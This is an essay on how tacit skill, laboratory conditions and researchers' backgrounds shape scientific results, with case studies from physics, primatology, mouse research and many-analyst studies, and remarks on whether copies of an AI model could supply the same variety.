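He also used fine Chinese silk where the Glasgow group had used steel piano wire. Silk gives a little under pressure, so the clamp doesn't have to be perfect. He greased the silk with lard or with grease from his own skin, which he got by running the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists copied the ear method and found that some people's grease worked reliably, some people's worked only occasionally, and some people's skin was too dry for it to work at all. They began to record in their notebooks whose grease was on the thread.

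Collins sorted most of these lessons into his five kinds of tacit knowledge. He found no sign that uncognizable knowledge had passed between the groups, because both already shared the broad "language of science". He expects differences in such knowledge to appear only when scientists with very different scientific world views meet. He did not ask what a written record or a video could have conveyed, but his account is detailed enough for a rough judgement.

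| What Glasgow learned | Collins's classification | Could writing carry it? | Could video carry it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To keep varying the set-up for days before believing a reading | Not sorted | Yes, with a count of the runs | Only if it included the failures |
| To use a poorer vacuum for exploratory runs | Concealed or mismatched salience | Yes | Yes, if it showed the pressure gauge |
| To use very short suspensions | Concealed or mismatched salience | Yes | Yes |
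| How carefully to adjust the clamp | Ostensive | Only in part | Mostly |
| Which fibre to use | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognised | Yes, once someone knew that it mattered | Only with a label |
| How much grease to apply | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognised | Poorly | In part, if matched to the readings |

More than half of the items on the list could have been written down, and some were already in print. Collins points out that a book by Braginsky and two colleagues included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, which readers could easily take for a schematic sketch. They also wrote that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal. Researchers at Glasgow had been using a different grease. Readers of the book had the facts but could not tell how much each one mattered, and a language model trained on the book would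 have been in the same position.

The right amount of grease is the hardest detail to specify in writing. A physicist whom Collins calls Ericson blamed one disappointing reading on the grease, judging from the line it had left on the crystal. With too much grease the crystal wobbles, and with too little the thread sticks and slips. Ericson could not say how much was right, but he could "sort of tell" by eye, after seeing many such lines and the readings that followed. A model might learn this from a few hundred photographs of grease lines, each labelled with its Q, but the laboratories would have had to take those photographs while the outcome was still uncertain.

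Collins proposes a simpler remedy, that scientists report how hard an experiment was. In his made-up example, a first success took 17 months and around 165 runs, and new samples now need about seven runs. People who expect to succeed within a day may take a week of failure as evidence that the original claim was false. AI agents could make the same mistake. If ten thousand copies of a model all tend to stop when a reading repeats, they will all report that the Moscow result was wrong, and their agreement will look like strong evidence. An operator could tell some of them to continue for another hundred runs, but would first have to suspect that stopping early was the problem.

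The difference between the laboratories soon narrowed. Sneddon's Glasgow doctoral thesis, *Investigations of Internal Mechanical Loss Factors of Test Mass Materials* (2001), reported a Q of 2.59 × 10⁸ for sapphire, then the highest measured outside Russia. In a working note for LIGO, the American gravitational wave project, Willems and Busby at Caltech described greasing their wires with lard. But the measurement remained difficult. When Glasgow physicists later hung one fused silica cylinder ten times, the energy loss they measured for one of its vibrations varied about fivefold.

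### The laser that would not work

In the early 1970s Collins had studied the TEA laser, a device with which it was easy to tell success from failure. It sends very short electrical pulses across carbon dioxide gas at atmospheric pressure. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalls that a working one could make the laboratory wall smoke. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it in 1970.

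Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the skill of building a TEA laser spread. He asked each laboratory he found to name others, and so identified seven in Britain that had built the laser or were trying to. A questionnaire to every British physics department, a check of grant applications and a citation search turned up no others. He interviewed members of all seven, and later members of the North American laboratories from which the technique had come to Britain.

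Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one also failed. Every laboratory that succeeded had exchanged visits, telephone calls or staff with one that already had a working laser. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a successful laser, could not make it work and gave up.

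In the interview with Physics Today, Collins describes one detail that kept some people from building a working laser. A lead connected the top electrode to a large capacitor, a device that stores electric charge. A long lead has high inductance, so it resists sudden changes in current, and the laser needed very sudden changes. People who had visited a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. People who had only a circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a longer lead up from it, and their lasers did not work. The diagram was correct for both versions because circuit diagrams show connections but not distances.

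A photograph would have shown the frame, but a viewer might have thought it was there only to save space. Collins has since explained the lead in print, so any model trained after that can learn about it.

In other cases the instructions were more exact than they needed to be. One laboratory supplied equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that builders had to follow them very precisely. Another found the machining impossibly difficult. A different British laboratory filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American one used aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins estimates that working together could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. A thousand agents that all followed the equations would never have discovered that banister rail was good enough. The laboratories learned this because some were less careful or had different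 materials to hand.

Written sources failed partly because scientists deliberately left things out. They wrote the early articles mainly to claim priority, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what one publishes is never enough to let someone else build the device. Hosts answered visitors' questions but volunteered little. One scientist admitted to telling "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A later article was much more detailed, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. Even so, one American group's first step was to telephone the authors to check the measurements.

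Secrecy cannot explain everything, because the builders didn't fully understand the laser themselves. One of them had four theories of how it worked that contradicted one another. Collins concedes that he chose a field that suited his argument. The laser was new, so nobody had learned the skill as a student, and much of the tacit knowledge was in objects he could look at.

### Traditions in theory and in instruments

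Theorists work mostly with pencil and paper, but even their methods can be hard to learn from print alone. In *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005), the historian David Kaiser follows the spread of Feynman diagrams, line drawings that Richard Feynman introduced in 1948 to keep track of long calculations about how particles interact. Each part of a diagram stands for part of an equation. Most of Feynman's first audience could not follow him. Freeman Dyson then wrote out rules for the diagrams and helped other young theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton learn them. Those theorists took the diagrams with them to their next jobs. Most of the early American users had been in contact with Feynman, Dyson or someone who had learned from them.

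Although the rules were in print, physicists at different universities came to draw the diagrams differently and use them for different purposes. Students tended to draw them as their teachers did and to use them for the calculations their teachers cared about. Geoffrey Chew's group at Berkeley diverged the most. Around 1960 Chew and his students used the diagrams to study the particles that make up atomic nuclei, while rejecting the quantum field theory from which Dyson had derived the rules. They gave the diagrams a new meaning and asked questions that a field theorist had little reason to ask.

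In *Spreading the Tools of Theory* (2004), Kaiser, Kenji Ito and Karl Hall compared how Feynman diagrams spread in the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union. Japanese theorists had little contact with the Americans but took up the diagrams quickly. Sin-Itiro Tomonaga's group in Tokyo had already been solving the same problems with similar methods. Soviet theorists, whom the Cold War had cut off from the West, took years longer. The Japanese case suggests that readers can learn a technique from print alone when they already have nearly all the background. The Soviet delay is harder to interpret, because many of the best Soviet theorists were also working on nuclear weapons.

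Like the Tokyo group, a language model has the advantage of having read widely in the surrounding field, but all its copies have read the same things. Theoretical traditions are probably the easiest of those described here to give to copies, because so much of the teaching consists of lecture notes, drawings and worked problems. An operator could train one copy on Berkeley's problem sets and another on Cornell's, but both would still miss what teachers said at the blackboard when a student's diagram was wrong.

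Peter Galison's *Image and Logic* (1997) describes similar lines of inheritance in two traditions of twentieth-century particle physics. Physicists in the image tradition photographed the tracks that particles leave in devices such as cloud chambers and bubble chambers. Those in the logic tradition used electronic counters, with circuits that registered when several detectors fired together. Physicists and their students usually moved from one image-making device to the next, or from one counter to the next, and seldom switched between traditions.

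Each tradition had its own standard of proof. Physicists in the image tradition would accept a single picture if it was clear enough. In 1964, a team at Brookhaven announced the discovery of the omega-minus particle from one bubble chamber photograph. Physicists in the logic tradition distrusted single events, since anything can happen once, and wanted many counts. The image physicists replied that a counter registers only what its builders set it to register, whereas a photograph may show something that nobody was looking for. By the 1980s, electronic detectors that could produce pictures of particle tracks had largely brought the traditions together.

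An operator could easily give half the copies of a model photographs and the other half counts, but this alone would leave them with the same standard of proof. Galison's physicists each acquired their standard over years of work with one kind of device and the people who built it. Now that Galison has described both standards, an operator could state either one in a sentence in a copy's instructions. This would be much harder for competing standards in a young field, because the people who hold them may not have noticed the difference.

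### Knowing the animals and the plants

Kinji Imanishi and his students at Kyoto University began studying wild Japanese monkeys in 1948. They learned to recognise individual monkeys, named them and followed the same groups for years, using food to draw them into the open. Many Western scientists at the time thought naming animals was sentimental and recorded them by age and sex instead.

This difference in method affected what the Japanese researchers could find. In 1958 Shunzo Kawamura and Masao Kawai each reported that a monkey's rank depended on its mother's rank. To discover this, an observer who sees an adult female threaten a young one has to record which female it was and whose daughter the young one was, not just their sex and rough age. That means following families for years.

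The best-known finding is that washing sweet potatoes spread among the monkeys on the island of Koshima. In 1953, a young female named Imo began to wash the sand off the potatoes that people gave them. By 1958, according to Kawai, 15 of the 19 monkeys aged between two and seven were washing theirs, compared with 2 of the 11 older ones. The Kyoto researchers saw this as a learned tradition. The psychologist Bennett Galef later objected that the habit had spread so slowly that each monkey could have learned it alone, perhaps with encouragement from the people handing out the potatoes. Even this argument depends on knowing which monkeys started washing and when, which the Kyoto researchers could report because they knew the animals individually.

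Kawai described their approach as *kyōkan*, a feeling of being at one with the animals. The anthropologist Pamela Asquith and others have linked it to a Japanese tradition of thought that separates humans from animals less sharply. A simpler explanation is that monkeys live wild in Japan, but not in Canada or in nearly all of the United States and Europe, so Japanese scientists could watch the same groups year after year without going abroad. Jane Goodall, who was English, also named the chimpanzees she began studying in 1960. A Japanese upbringing may therefore have made this method more likely, but it was not necessary.

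Computers can already do some of this work. Schofield and colleagues showed in 2019 that a neural network could identify individual chimpanzees in field video collected over 14 years, with over 90% accuracy. Copies of a model could each follow a different group of monkeys in this way and build up different knowledge. The harder part was deciding to follow individuals before anyone knew that it would be worthwhile, but a model trained today will have read that it is.

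Barbara McClintock, who studied the genetics of maize, is the usual example of a scientist whose closeness to an organism led to a discovery. In the 1940s she found that some genetic elements can move from one place on the chromosomes to another, and she received a Nobel Prize for this in 1983. Evelyn Fox Keller published a biography of her that year, *A Feeling for the Organism*, based partly on long interviews. McClintock told Keller that she watched her plants grow from seedlings and knew each one in the field. When she studied the chromosomes of a mould under the microscope, she felt as if she were among them.

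Keller argues that this attention helped McClintock take exceptions seriously when others might have ignored them. For example, on some maize leaves McClintock noticed pairs of neighbouring patches, one with more streaks than usual and the other with fewer. She concluded that when a single cell had divided, one of the two new cells had gained something the other had lost. According to Keller, other geneticists did not understand her results, partly because they did not share her way of seeing.

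Nathaniel Comfort disputes much of this in *The Tangled Field* (2001), which draws on McClintock's research notes. He argues that other geneticists accepted fairly quickly that the elements moved. They doubted her larger theory that the elements control how an organism develops, which most biologists still do not accept in the form she gave it. Comfort regards the story of the ignored genius as partly a legend that McClintock herself helped create late in life. Her notes show systematic crosses and extensive, careful record-keeping behind what she called intuition.

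Keller's evidence for how McClintock made discoveries is largely what McClintock remembered decades later. Relying on interviews is a problem for any study of tacit knowledge, because people can't reliably report what they know but can't put into words. Her notes are better evidence of what she did, but she may not have written down why she noticed a particular leaf.

Much of what McClintock used could reach a model through records of her crosses and photographs of leaves and kernels, if Comfort is right. On Keller's account, those records would leave out something important that came from tending the plants. McClintock's own description is mostly about looking, though, and it is easier to give a machine long observation than the experience of having a body. An operator could assign each copy its own field and let it build up years of notes. But a copy that has to process a million plants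 a day might form the habit of discarding the odd ones.

### What chosen cases cannot settle

Sociologists and historians usually choose cases in which something interesting has already happened. They seldom write about a laboratory where scientists quickly replicate a result by following the published method. Their studies therefore show that missing tacit skill can delay good scientists, but not how often it does.

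These studies also lack a comparison group. When the Glasgow group measured a high Q, they had used silk thread, lard and a new crystal, worked a week of very long days, and had a visit from Checkhov. Nobody knows which of these were necessary. Collins mentions that an Australian group briefly reported repeating the Russian result independently in July 1999, using tungsten wire, so at least one laboratory may have succeeded without a visit. To find out what the visits added, someone would have had to send a visitor to some laboratories, a video to others and only a written protocol to the rest.

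Distrust of a result can delay a group just as a lack of skill can. A group that doubts a result gives up sooner, and from outside it looks the same as a group that cannot do the experiment. A physicist told Collins that helium–neon lasers need so much patience to get started that nobody would believe they could work without already knowing it. Glasgow's visits gave its physicists both skill and confidence, so the effects of the two cannot be separated in that case. In the TEA laser study, secrecy is another explanation for the delay.

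AI copies would need a different remedy under each explanation. If Glasgow had mainly lacked confidence, copies in its place would need only to know that the high reading was real and might take a hundred attempts to get. If the problem was secrecy, they would need Moscow's notebooks. If it was a lack of skill, they would need to hang crystals themselves or learn from a machine that had done so.

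## Experiments that hold the question fixed and vary the laboratory or the researcher

Western physicists took twenty years to match Moscow's sapphire results, but the story doesn't show which difference between the laboratories caused the delay. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by giving several laboratories or researchers the same question and keeping nearly everything else the same.

### The same mice in three laboratories

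Inbred mice suit this kind of experiment because animals of one strain and sex are genetically identical, so genes cannot explain a difference in their behaviour between two laboratories. Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek (1999), in *Genetics of mouse behavior*, tested eight genetic types of mouse on six behaviours in Portland, Edmonton and Albany at the same time.

*Genes, Environments, and Mouse Behavior* (Crabbe, 2004) describes a team's efforts to make the laboratories alike. They used the same food, bedding, light cycle and cage-changing schedule. They set up matings on the same day, built or bought identical apparatus and followed the same test protocols. Many researchers believed that the stress of shipping changed how mice behave, so the team also had some mice shipped from a breeder, and found that shipping made almost no difference.

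Despite these precautions, the 379 mice behaved somewhat differently from one laboratory to the next. Anxious mice tend to avoid the open arms of a plus maze, a raised, cross-shaped platform with two walled arms and two open ones. In this test, the mice in Edmonton seemed less anxious than those elsewhere. In some strains, the response to cocaine also depended on the laboratory. This is a more serious problem because it can change how the strains compare with one another, whereas a difference that affected every strain equally would not.

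*Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* reports a later experiment in which several European laboratories compared two common mouse strains in a similar raised maze. One strain stretched forward to investigate more often than the other in Giessen but less often in Munich, and the strains did not differ in Münster, Zürich or Utrecht. For most behaviours, though, the laboratory changed the size of the difference between strains but not its direction.

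Crabbe warns against reading too much into such results. In the three-laboratory study, a mouse's genetic type mattered more than the laboratory for nearly every behaviour, and the strains ranked almost identically in their preference for alcohol at all three sites. He and Wahlsten also found that differences between strains in how much they moved around an open arena, measured in 2002, very closely matched those in studies from 1953 and 1968. Strong effects can therefore survive a change of laboratory and half a century of changes in equipment, but weaker effects, often the ones researchers still argue about, are more at risk.

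### The experimenter's body as part of the apparatus

The three laboratories necessarily had different people handling the mice, and Crabbe suspects this was one source of the differences. His evidence comes from the laboratory of Jeffrey Mogil, a pain researcher. Over several years, 12 people there had dipped the tails of 8,034 mice in 49°C water and timed how long each mouse took to pull its tail out. Mogil and Elissa Chesler used a program that repeatedly split these records by whichever factor best separated fast mice from slow ones. The most important factor was who had done the test, closely followed by the mouse's genetic type. Season, crowding in the cage and time of day also mattered.

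Chesler and Mogil could have drawn the wrong conclusion from the records, since one person might have tested mostly in winter or mostly one strain. They therefore tested 192 new mice of three strains on a single day, with two experimenters. The experimenter, the strain and the time of day all affected the results again.

Mogil's team later found one reason why. McGill University's *The scent of a man* (2014) reports that a man's presence stressed mice and rats about as much as 15 minutes of confinement in a tube, and that the stress made them less sensitive to pain. Women had no such effect. A T-shirt that a man had worn overnight had the same effect as the man himself. According to Scientific American's *Male researchers stress out rodents*, male guinea pigs, cats and dogs also had the effect, and collaborators in Sweden repeated some of the experiments with the same results.

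A scientist's body can thus change a measurement without the scientist doing anything. The Glasgow physicists, by contrast, knew that they were putting grease from their own skin on the thread. Protocols don't mention the experimenter's smell, and a language model that had read every pain study published before 2014 would have had little reason to suspect that it affected the results.

Researchers disagree about how easy the problem is to fix. Mogil said the effect wore off, so a man could sit with the animals for a while before testing them. But *Sex-specific stress and biobehavioral responses to human experimenters in rats* reports that the effect on rats did not fade with time. The study also found that smell alone could not explain the effect and that female rats were more susceptible than males.

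Burdge, Jhumka and colleagues built a robot arm that pokes a mouse's paw while its operator sits in another room or across the city (*Remote automated delivery of mechanical stimuli coupled to brain recordings*, 2025). When two experienced researchers pressed thin filaments against the paws by hand, one got significantly more reactions than the other, probably because that researcher held the filaments in place for longer. When two people used the robot remotely, their results did not differ significantly.

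With the robot, Burdge and colleagues could also keep the poking the same and change only who was in the room. Male and female mice reacted differently to a pinprick when one researcher was present, but not when another was or when the room was empty. In a second experiment with three men and three women, female mice reacted to lighter pressure than male mice did, but only when a man was there. Six people are too few to say much about men and women in general. The team also measured several kinds of reaction, and many of the differences only just reached statistical significance, so some may be due to chance. They suspect that anxiety, hygiene and pets at home matter as well as sex.

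The robot did not remove people completely, because one man handled and set up all the mice in the second experiment. Burdge and colleagues think this may explain why a trace of the sex difference remained when the room was empty.

### True in one laboratory only

Researchers usually respond to these differences by standardising. They use animals of one strain and one age, keep them in identical cages and have one person test them all. The animals then vary less, so a treatment's effect is easier to see.

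von Kortzfleisch, Ambrée and colleagues (2022), in *Do multiple experimenters improve the reproducibility of animal studies?*, explain what can go wrong. Standardising assumes that a treatment has one fixed effect, which other sources of variation merely hide. If the effect depends on conditions such as noise or who handles the mice, a standardised study measures the effect under one set of conditions, and often nobody knows which of them mattered. Its result is a "local truth". Another careful laboratory standardises to different conditions and finds a different local truth, and each may suspect the other of sloppiness.

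A little algebra shows why larger studies don't solve this. Let τ² be the variance of a treatment's effect between laboratories, and s² the variance that comes from chance differences between animals. If k laboratories share N animals equally, the error variance of their combined estimate is roughly

τ²/k + s²/N

Extra animals shrink only the second part, and so does standardising, because it lowers s². Only more laboratories shrink the first part.

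Suppose, with invented numbers, that τ is 10 percentage points and that chance adds a typical error of another 10 points in a study of 24 animals. A single laboratory calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true effect in 95% of studies. Because the laboratory knows only about the chance error, its interval contains the average effect across laboratories only about 83% of the time. With 96 animals, chance adds only 5 points and the interval is half as wide, but the estimate is only a little more accurate, so the interval contains the average effect only about 62% of the time.

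In *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples* (2018), Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues looked for this pattern in real data. They collected 50 studies of whether cooling rodents after a stroke reduces brain damage. Cooling reduced the damaged area by 47.8% on average, which they took as the true effect. They then simulated 100,000 new studies, each with 24 animals from one randomly chosen laboratory, and repeated this with the 24 animals divided among two, three or four laboratories.

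| Laboratories sharing 24 animals | Intervals that contained the true effect | Studies that missed the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% |
| 3 | 83% | 13% |
| 4 | 87% | 13% |

The single-laboratory studies usually detected that cooling worked, but more than half of them were wrong about how well it worked. Adding a second laboratory helped most. Voelkl and colleagues found the same improvement for 12 other treatments of stroke, heart attack and breast cancer. Using more animals in one laboratory made the intervals less reliable, as the algebra predicts. But in very small studies, with only 12 animals in total, the share that missed the effect of cooling rose from 30% with one laboratory to 36% with three.

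These figures probably exaggerate the effect of changing only the laboratory. *Reproducible preclinical research*, a commentary in the same journal issue, notes that the original studies also used animals of different strains and ages. The "true" effect was also an average over laboratories, so a sample of several laboratories was bound to come closer to it. That average is still a reasonable target for a drug that doctors will use in many hospitals.

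Since running a study in several places is expensive, researchers have tried to create the variety within one laboratory, so far without much success. Von Kortzfleisch and colleagues ran the same mouse experiment in three laboratories, once with a single experimenter in each and once with three. The results were no more consistent with three experimenters, because experimenters added less variation than laboratories did. This seems to conflict with Mogil's records, in which the experimenter mattered most, but those records all came from one laboratory.

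In *Using mice from different breeding sites fails to improve replicability of results* (2023), Jaric, Voelkl and colleagues instead mixed mice from five breeding sites. One woman ran the tests in six laboratories in Bern and Zürich, using the same equipment and protocol. Mixing the mice did not make the results more replicable, because the breeding site accounted for only 4.0% of the variation, compared with 11.2% for the test laboratory. A statistical method that used a mouse's measurements to identify its laboratory was right 66% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Jaric and colleagues suspect that the differences between laboratories came from cages, ventilation and daily care, which each laboratory chose for itself.

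### What a thousand identical laboratories would agree on

Several groups are now building robotic laboratories, and the obvious way to expand is to install the same machine many times. Suppose an operator runs a thousand of them with the same strain of mouse, the same cages and the same protocol. To the extent that the laboratories share their conditions, they share the same local truth, so the first part of the error stays at τ² however many laboratories there are. Their results would agree almost perfectly and could all be wrong about mice kept in other conditions.

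Two decades ago, Crabbe described the danger of making laboratories run by humans follow one standard, as had been proposed. Researchers would all miss a gene that has no visible effect under the standard conditions, and they would all spend time studying effects that appear only under those conditions. They would also underestimate how much genes matter, because a gene's effects often depend on the surroundings. He doubted that replacing the experimenter with automation would solve the problem.

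The laboratories would be hard to make identical, as Jaric and colleagues discovered, so some accidental differences would remain. Automated laboratories could also create variety on purpose, more cheaply than people can. An operator could give each laboratory a randomly chosen temperature, light cycle and strain of mouse, and record everything. Copies of one AI model could run all the laboratories, because this variety comes from the conditions and does not require the copies to think differently.

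The failed attempts with experimenters and breeding sites show that the main difficulty is choosing conditions that matter. Records help with this. Mogil's laboratory discovered the experimenter's influence only because it had noted who tested each mouse, along with the season, humidity and time of day, years before anyone planned to use the information. A robotic laboratory could log far more, but its designers would still decide which sensors to install. Without a sensor for smell, its log would not have included the scent of male experimenters.

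### Seventy-three teams and one question

Studies of data analysis show more directly what researchers themselves contribute, because the work doesn't involve mice or cages. In a many-analyst study, an organiser gives many teams the same data and question and compares their answers. The spread between the answers is called analytic variation.

In *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty*, Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, such as pensions and help for the unemployed. Each team had the same answers from an international survey and figures on immigration to each country. Teams could compare countries with many immigrants to countries with few, or follow each country as its number of immigrants changed. They also chose which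 survey questions to count as measures of support, which countries to include and what else to adjust for.

The teams submitted more than 1,200 statistical models. About 58% showed no clear effect, 25% showed that immigration reduced support, and 17% showed that immigration increased it. The teams rejected the hypothesis in about 61% of their conclusions, supported it in 26%, and said in the rest that the data could not settle it.

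Breznau and colleagues measured the researchers' expertise, their attitudes to immigration and what they expected to find. None of this predicted the results well. They also coded over a hundred decisions that the teams made in their analyses. Even when these decisions were considered alongside the researchers' characteristics, more than 95% of the variation in the numerical results remained unexplained.

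George Borjas and Breznau later reanalysed the same results and found that teams who favoured immigration tended to report that it raised support for welfare, while teams who opposed it tended to report the reverse. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports an average gap of 0.028 between the two groups' estimated effects, based on the 42 teams that had a stated position for or against immigration.

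Both findings can be true. Suppose two camps of equal size differ on average by a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely results spread. A team's camp would then explain under 3% of the variation between teams. The average gap would still matter if one camp did most of the research on a topic, because its errors would not cancel out. Miao and colleagues also report the gap as 0.6 in Z statistics, which divide each estimate by its uncertainty. Researchers usually want a Z of about 2 before they claim an effect.

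This evidence has weaknesses. Few participants wanted less immigration, so the comparison has only a small number of teams on that side. Nobody can assign political views to researchers at random, and people who differ in their views may also differ in their training. Borjas and Breznau did find a plausible way for views to affect results, since teams with strong views on either side chose methods that other participants rated lower.

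If expertise and beliefs explain little of the spread in results, copies of one model may not need separate lives to produce a similar spread. Random choices among reasonable methods might be enough. Copies don't seem to need separate lives to reproduce the political gap either, since AI agents that had only been told to hold opposing views on immigration produced a gap of similar size. However, Breznau and colleagues measured only a few traits. The unexplained 95% would include the effects of any they didn't measure, such as a distrust of a certain kind of statistical model that a researcher picked up from a supervisor.

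### Ecologists and two unpublished datasets

Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Same data, different analysts*, found a similar spread in ecology, where few people have strong feelings about the answers. This suggests that politics and the softness of social science are not the only causes. They recruited 174 teams with 246 analysts, gave them two unpublished datasets, and asked them whether blue tit nestlings grow less when they have more siblings and how grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings.

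On average, the 141 usable results for the blue tits clearly showed less growth with more siblings. But the effects ranged from large to almost zero, and a few were statistically significant in the opposite direction. The 85 results for the eucalyptus averaged close to zero, but about a third were significant in one direction or the other, and several were far from the rest.

So someone who read only one blue tit study would probably have learned the right direction of the effect, but someone who read only one eucalyptus study might have become convinced of an effect that most teams did not find. The difference depends on how strong the effect is, as it did with Crabbe's mice.

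Gould and colleagues also asked peer reviewers to rate the methods. Results far from the average were no more likely to have poor ratings than results near it, and they did not tend to come from teams that had chosen unusual variables. This makes it harder to collect a thousand analyses and throw out the bad ones, because experts reading the methods could not tell which analyses would give unusual answers. The average is not necessarily right, so an outlying analysis may sometimes be the better one.

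### When teams design their own tests

In many-analyst studies, the data already exist. In *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests* (2020), Justin Landy and colleagues let researchers decide what data to collect. Fifteen teams independently designed studies to test the same five hypotheses in psychology, including that people trust a negotiator less after an extreme first offer. The organisers then randomly assigned more than 15,000 participants to the teams' versions, so their results could not differ merely because the versions had attracted different people.

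For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. The combined results supported two of the hypotheses and not the other three. The teams' skill explained practically none of the variation, since no team consistently designed studies that found larger effects.

The Many Labs projects gave every site the same materials and varied the place and the participants. In the first, Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) retested 13 findings from psychology with 36 groups of people. Ten held up consistently, and whether an effect appeared depended much more on which effect it was than on where the test took place. The second (2018) tested 28 findings with about 15,000 people from 36 countries and territories, and about half held up. Most of the 28 varied little between sites, and the effects that failed generally failed everywhere.

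The choice of laboratory thus seems to affect results much less in psychology than in mouse research, at least when participants just read questions on a screen. They visit for half an hour, whereas the mice live in the laboratory. Many Labs also selected short, simple tasks that would run the same way at many sites, so its results are weak evidence about experiments in which the researcher's skill with an instrument could make a difference.

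A later project in the series tested a common excuse for failed replications, that the people repeating the study lacked the original team's know-how. Charles Ebersole and colleagues (2020) took ten findings that had failed to replicate, often under protocols to which the original authors had objected. They tested each finding with the old protocol and with a new one that experts had reviewed in advance. The new protocols did hardly any better. A lack of tacit knowledge probably didn't cause these failures, though the experts could pass on only what they could put into words, and nobody visited the replicating labs as a member of the Moscow group had visited Glasgow.

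In Many Labs, different sites using identical materials mostly got similar results, but in Landy's study, different teams' materials produced opposite results even with participants assigned at random. In this part of psychology, most of the variety seems to come from how researchers turn an idea into a test. An operator who wanted variety from AI copies would gain little by having them run the same questionnaire in forty cities. It would be better to have them design forty tests separately, if they could avoid designing the same one.

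### Variety that finds something and variety that is noise

Critics argue that much of the spread in many-analyst studies comes from vague questions. Their main example is a study by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), who asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for these players to almost three times the odds. Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl (2021) reanalysed the data and argued that the teams had not all answered the same question. Some asked whether dark-skinned players get more red cards for whatever reason, while others asked whether referees treat them differently from otherwise similar players, and so adjusted for factors such as position. When Auspurg and Brüderl fixed one precise question, much of the spread disappeared.

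The same objection applies to "support for social policies" and perhaps to the effect of grass cover on seedlings. Maya Mathur and colleagues (2023) added that nearly all the effects in the immigration study were small. Two teams may disagree about whether an effect is statistically significant but agree that it is close to zero.

If the critics are right, part of the disagreement was useful. Two teams that read a question differently show that the organiser unknowingly asked two questions, which can then be answered separately. Copies of one model that all read the question the same way would agree, and nobody would learn that it was ambiguous.

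The mouse studies offer a similar way to tell useful variety from noise. A difference between laboratories has led to a discovery once researchers can identify the condition that causes it and make the effect come and go by changing that condition. Mogil's team did this when they replaced the male experimenter with his T-shirt. Until then, the difference between male and female experimenters had been part of the unexplained variation that made pain studies hard to repeat. The differences between the six laboratories in Jaric's tests may lead to a similar discovery, or to nothing of interest.

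Noise has a more modest use. If the results of 73 teams spread widely around an answer, a reader learns that any one team's confidence interval was too narrow, and the average may be more accurate than most of the individual results. Neither benefit requires lasting differences between the teams, since it is enough for each to make its arbitrary choices independently.

Asking each team to analyse the data again from scratch could show how much of the spread is of this kind. If a team's second answer differed from its first as much as from other teams' answers, training and beliefs could not be the main cause. The repeat is hard to arrange with people, who remember their first analysis. With an AI copy, an operator can start a new session without the notes from the last one.

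## Statistical studies of scientists' life histories and training

In the experiments with many teams, the organisers chose the question. Scientists usually choose their own, and their life histories may influence that choice more than how they analyse someone else's data. Childhoods can't be assigned at random, so economists and sociologists look for patterns in large records of patents, papers and firms. They also look for chance events that changed whom some researchers met.

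### Who invents for women

Women's health is a good place to look for such a pattern, because software can often detect from a patent's text whether an invention is meant for women. For a 2021 paper in *Science*, Rembrand Koning, Sampsa Samila and John-Paul Ferguson ran a program from the US National Library of Medicine over the title, abstract and opening summary of 441,504 US medical patents from 1976 to 2010, according to Koning's article in The Conversation. The program sorts medical texts by subject, including whether they concern women or men in particular. All-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health, according to IESE Insight's *Patently underrepresented*.

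The gap is modest in absolute terms, and most patents by women were not specifically for women. By the estimate in The Conversation, equal numbers of male and female inventors would have produced 6,500 more inventions for women, an increase of 12%. This implies that the data include about 54,000 such patents, roughly one in eight. If all-male teams were close to that average, about 12 in 100 of their patents focused on women's health, compared with 16 or 17 in 100 for all-female teams.

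Part of the gap arises because women more often work in fields such as gynaecology, but the gap also appears within narrow areas such as atrial flutter, a heart rhythm disorder. Women were more likely than men to test whether an invention affected the sexes differently. IESE Insight reports that male inventors focused less often than women on the health of either sex, so women may be quicker to notice that sex matters.

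These comparisons cannot show that being a woman leads an inventor to work on women's health. Employers may give such projects to women, and women who became inventors when few others did may have been unusual in other ways. If experience is the cause, we can't tell from the patents which experience matters. Linda Griffith, an MIT professor, studies endometriosis, a painful disease that has affected her too. Patricia Bath invented a laser treatment for cataracts after observing that Black Americans were twice as likely as white Americans to be blind. Someone else could have found that pattern in clinic records, so her case fits the weaker version of standpoint theory.

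An earlier study by the same team, *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2020), came closer to identifying a cause. The team compared research areas, each a pairing of a disease with a technology, as their share of female inventors changed. They controlled for anything constant about an area, and for any change common to a whole disease or a whole technology in a given year. This would exclude the effect of a national campaign against breast cancer, for example, if it affected that disease across all technologies. When the share of female inventors rose by ten percentage points, the share of female-focused patents still rose by 1.2 points. This doesn't prove that the female inventors caused the increase, because a new grant for one technology in one disease could both attract women and lead to more inventions for women.

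The effect appeared only for teams led by women. Areas where more women had supporting roles did not produce more inventions for women. Similarly, an operator might gain little from giving AI copies different experiences if they all carry out one lead agent's plan.

### Makers and customers who resemble each other

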